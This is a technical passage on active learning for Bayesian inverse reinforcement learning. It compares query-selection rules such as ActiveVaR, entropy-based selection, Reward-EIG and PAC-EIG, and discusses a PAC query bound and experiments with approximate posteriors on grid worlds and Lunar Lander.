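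*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which ActiveVaR queries the less useful of two states. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state, where the actions earn 10 and −10. The robot cannot tell which action is better in either state. With γ = 0.9, it could lose 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR queries the first. If the robot is equally likely to start in either state, a clear answer about the first lowers its expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while one about the second would lower it to 1. The problem arises when the expert labels one action at a time, since a full demonstration from the first state would show both choices.

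### Asking where an answer is informative

Another approach, choosing the square where the expert's action is hardest to predict, fails to separate the expert's randomness from doubt about the reward. After one demonstrated detour on the six squares, the observer predicts that the expert will go up from A with probability 74% and down from F with probability 59%. The entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is 0.82 bits at A and 0.97 bits at F, so this rule selects F. But the expert's action probabilities at F are the same under both hypotheses about the wet floor, so a single move there gives no information about which hypothesis is correct.

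Expected information gain corrects for this. Let $p_r$ be the expert's action probabilities in a state under reward r, and $\bar p$ their average over the posterior. For a single move, the gain is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_{r\mid D}\big[H(p_r)\big],$$

where H is the entropy. The second term subtracts the randomness that would remain if the observer knew the reward. The gain is about 0.11 bits at A and exactly 0 at F.

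*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* demonstrates the same failure in an earlier rule for requesting whole trajectories. Its test grid contains a "jail" that the agent cannot leave and where every action has the same effect. The expert's choice there is always unpredictable, so the entropy rule selected the jail for every query, which provided no useful information. Two rules based on information gain led to an optimal policy within 10 queries on all 16 test grids.

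The paper also criticises a 2009 rule that measures the entropy of the posterior over the expert's action probabilities. In its example, the rule favours a state where the best action is already known, because two possible rewards imply slightly different probabilities for that action (99.97% and 99.999% with the stated β = 2). The version used in the paper's experiments sorts probabilities into ten bins and would presumably treat these two as equal, so the example does not show that this version fails.

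One of the proposed rules, Reward-EIG, maximises information about the reward itself. The other, PAC-EIG, targets only information that could improve the apprentice, namely whether each action in each state would beat the apprentice's choice and whether the advantage exceeds (1 − γ)ε. It selects the starting state whose demonstration should reveal the most about these two questions.

This leads to a guarantee. The aim is a policy whose loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. If no policy meets this condition, there must be a state where the apprentice's action has a real chance of being clearly worse than another. A Boltzmann expert is more likely to choose the better action, so observing one move there provides a minimum amount of information in expectation. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the expected number of queries is at most

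$$\frac{8\ln 3\;|A|^4\,|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2},$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 360 billion. In the experiments on such grids, with two possible starting states, PAC-EIG met the condition within about 50 queries. The theorem shows that the process ends, but it is no help in planning how many demonstrations to collect.

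PAC-EIG did much better than ActiveVaR on those grids. On 8 × 8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, ActiveVaR did about as well as both information-gain rules. The guarantee assumes a finite set of states, known transition probabilities and a known β. Its probability is calculated under the posterior, so a posterior concentrated on one wrong reward satisfies the condition before the first query.

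### When the posterior does not learn from the answers

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested how well the approximate posteriors support these choices. On random grids, each method used Reward-EIG to request up to 30 five-step demonstrations. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after 10 queries.

AVRIL's failure is consistent with the earlier analysis of its objective, in which the width of the posterior depends on λ but not on the number of demonstrations. If a requested demonstration doesn't reduce the stated uncertainty, the rule for choosing the next request can't account for what has already been learned. But AVRIL also learns poor rewards from the demonstrations it receives. Training ValueWalk on the demonstrations that AVRIL requested would separate the effect of poor requests from the effect of poor learning, but the study doesn't report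 this test.

QVIRL also worked with active queries on Lunar Lander. It started with one expert trajectory, chose among 100 candidate states, and received a ten-step demonstration from each state it selected. Choosing states with either Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR clearly outperformed random choice over 10 runs. The candidates came from expert data, and the experimenters modified the simulator to start from any of them. A real spacecraft can't be placed in a chosen state this way. Candidates from expert data may also miss the situations where the apprentice needs the most help.

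Choosing which state to query requires less accuracy than deciding when to stop querying. If a method understates every possible loss by the same factor, ActiveVaR still selects the same state. Uneven overconfidence is more harmful because it can change which state is selected. A mean-field network that is too confident between two demonstrated regions will steer queries away from the gap, and the error will persist without new demonstrations there.
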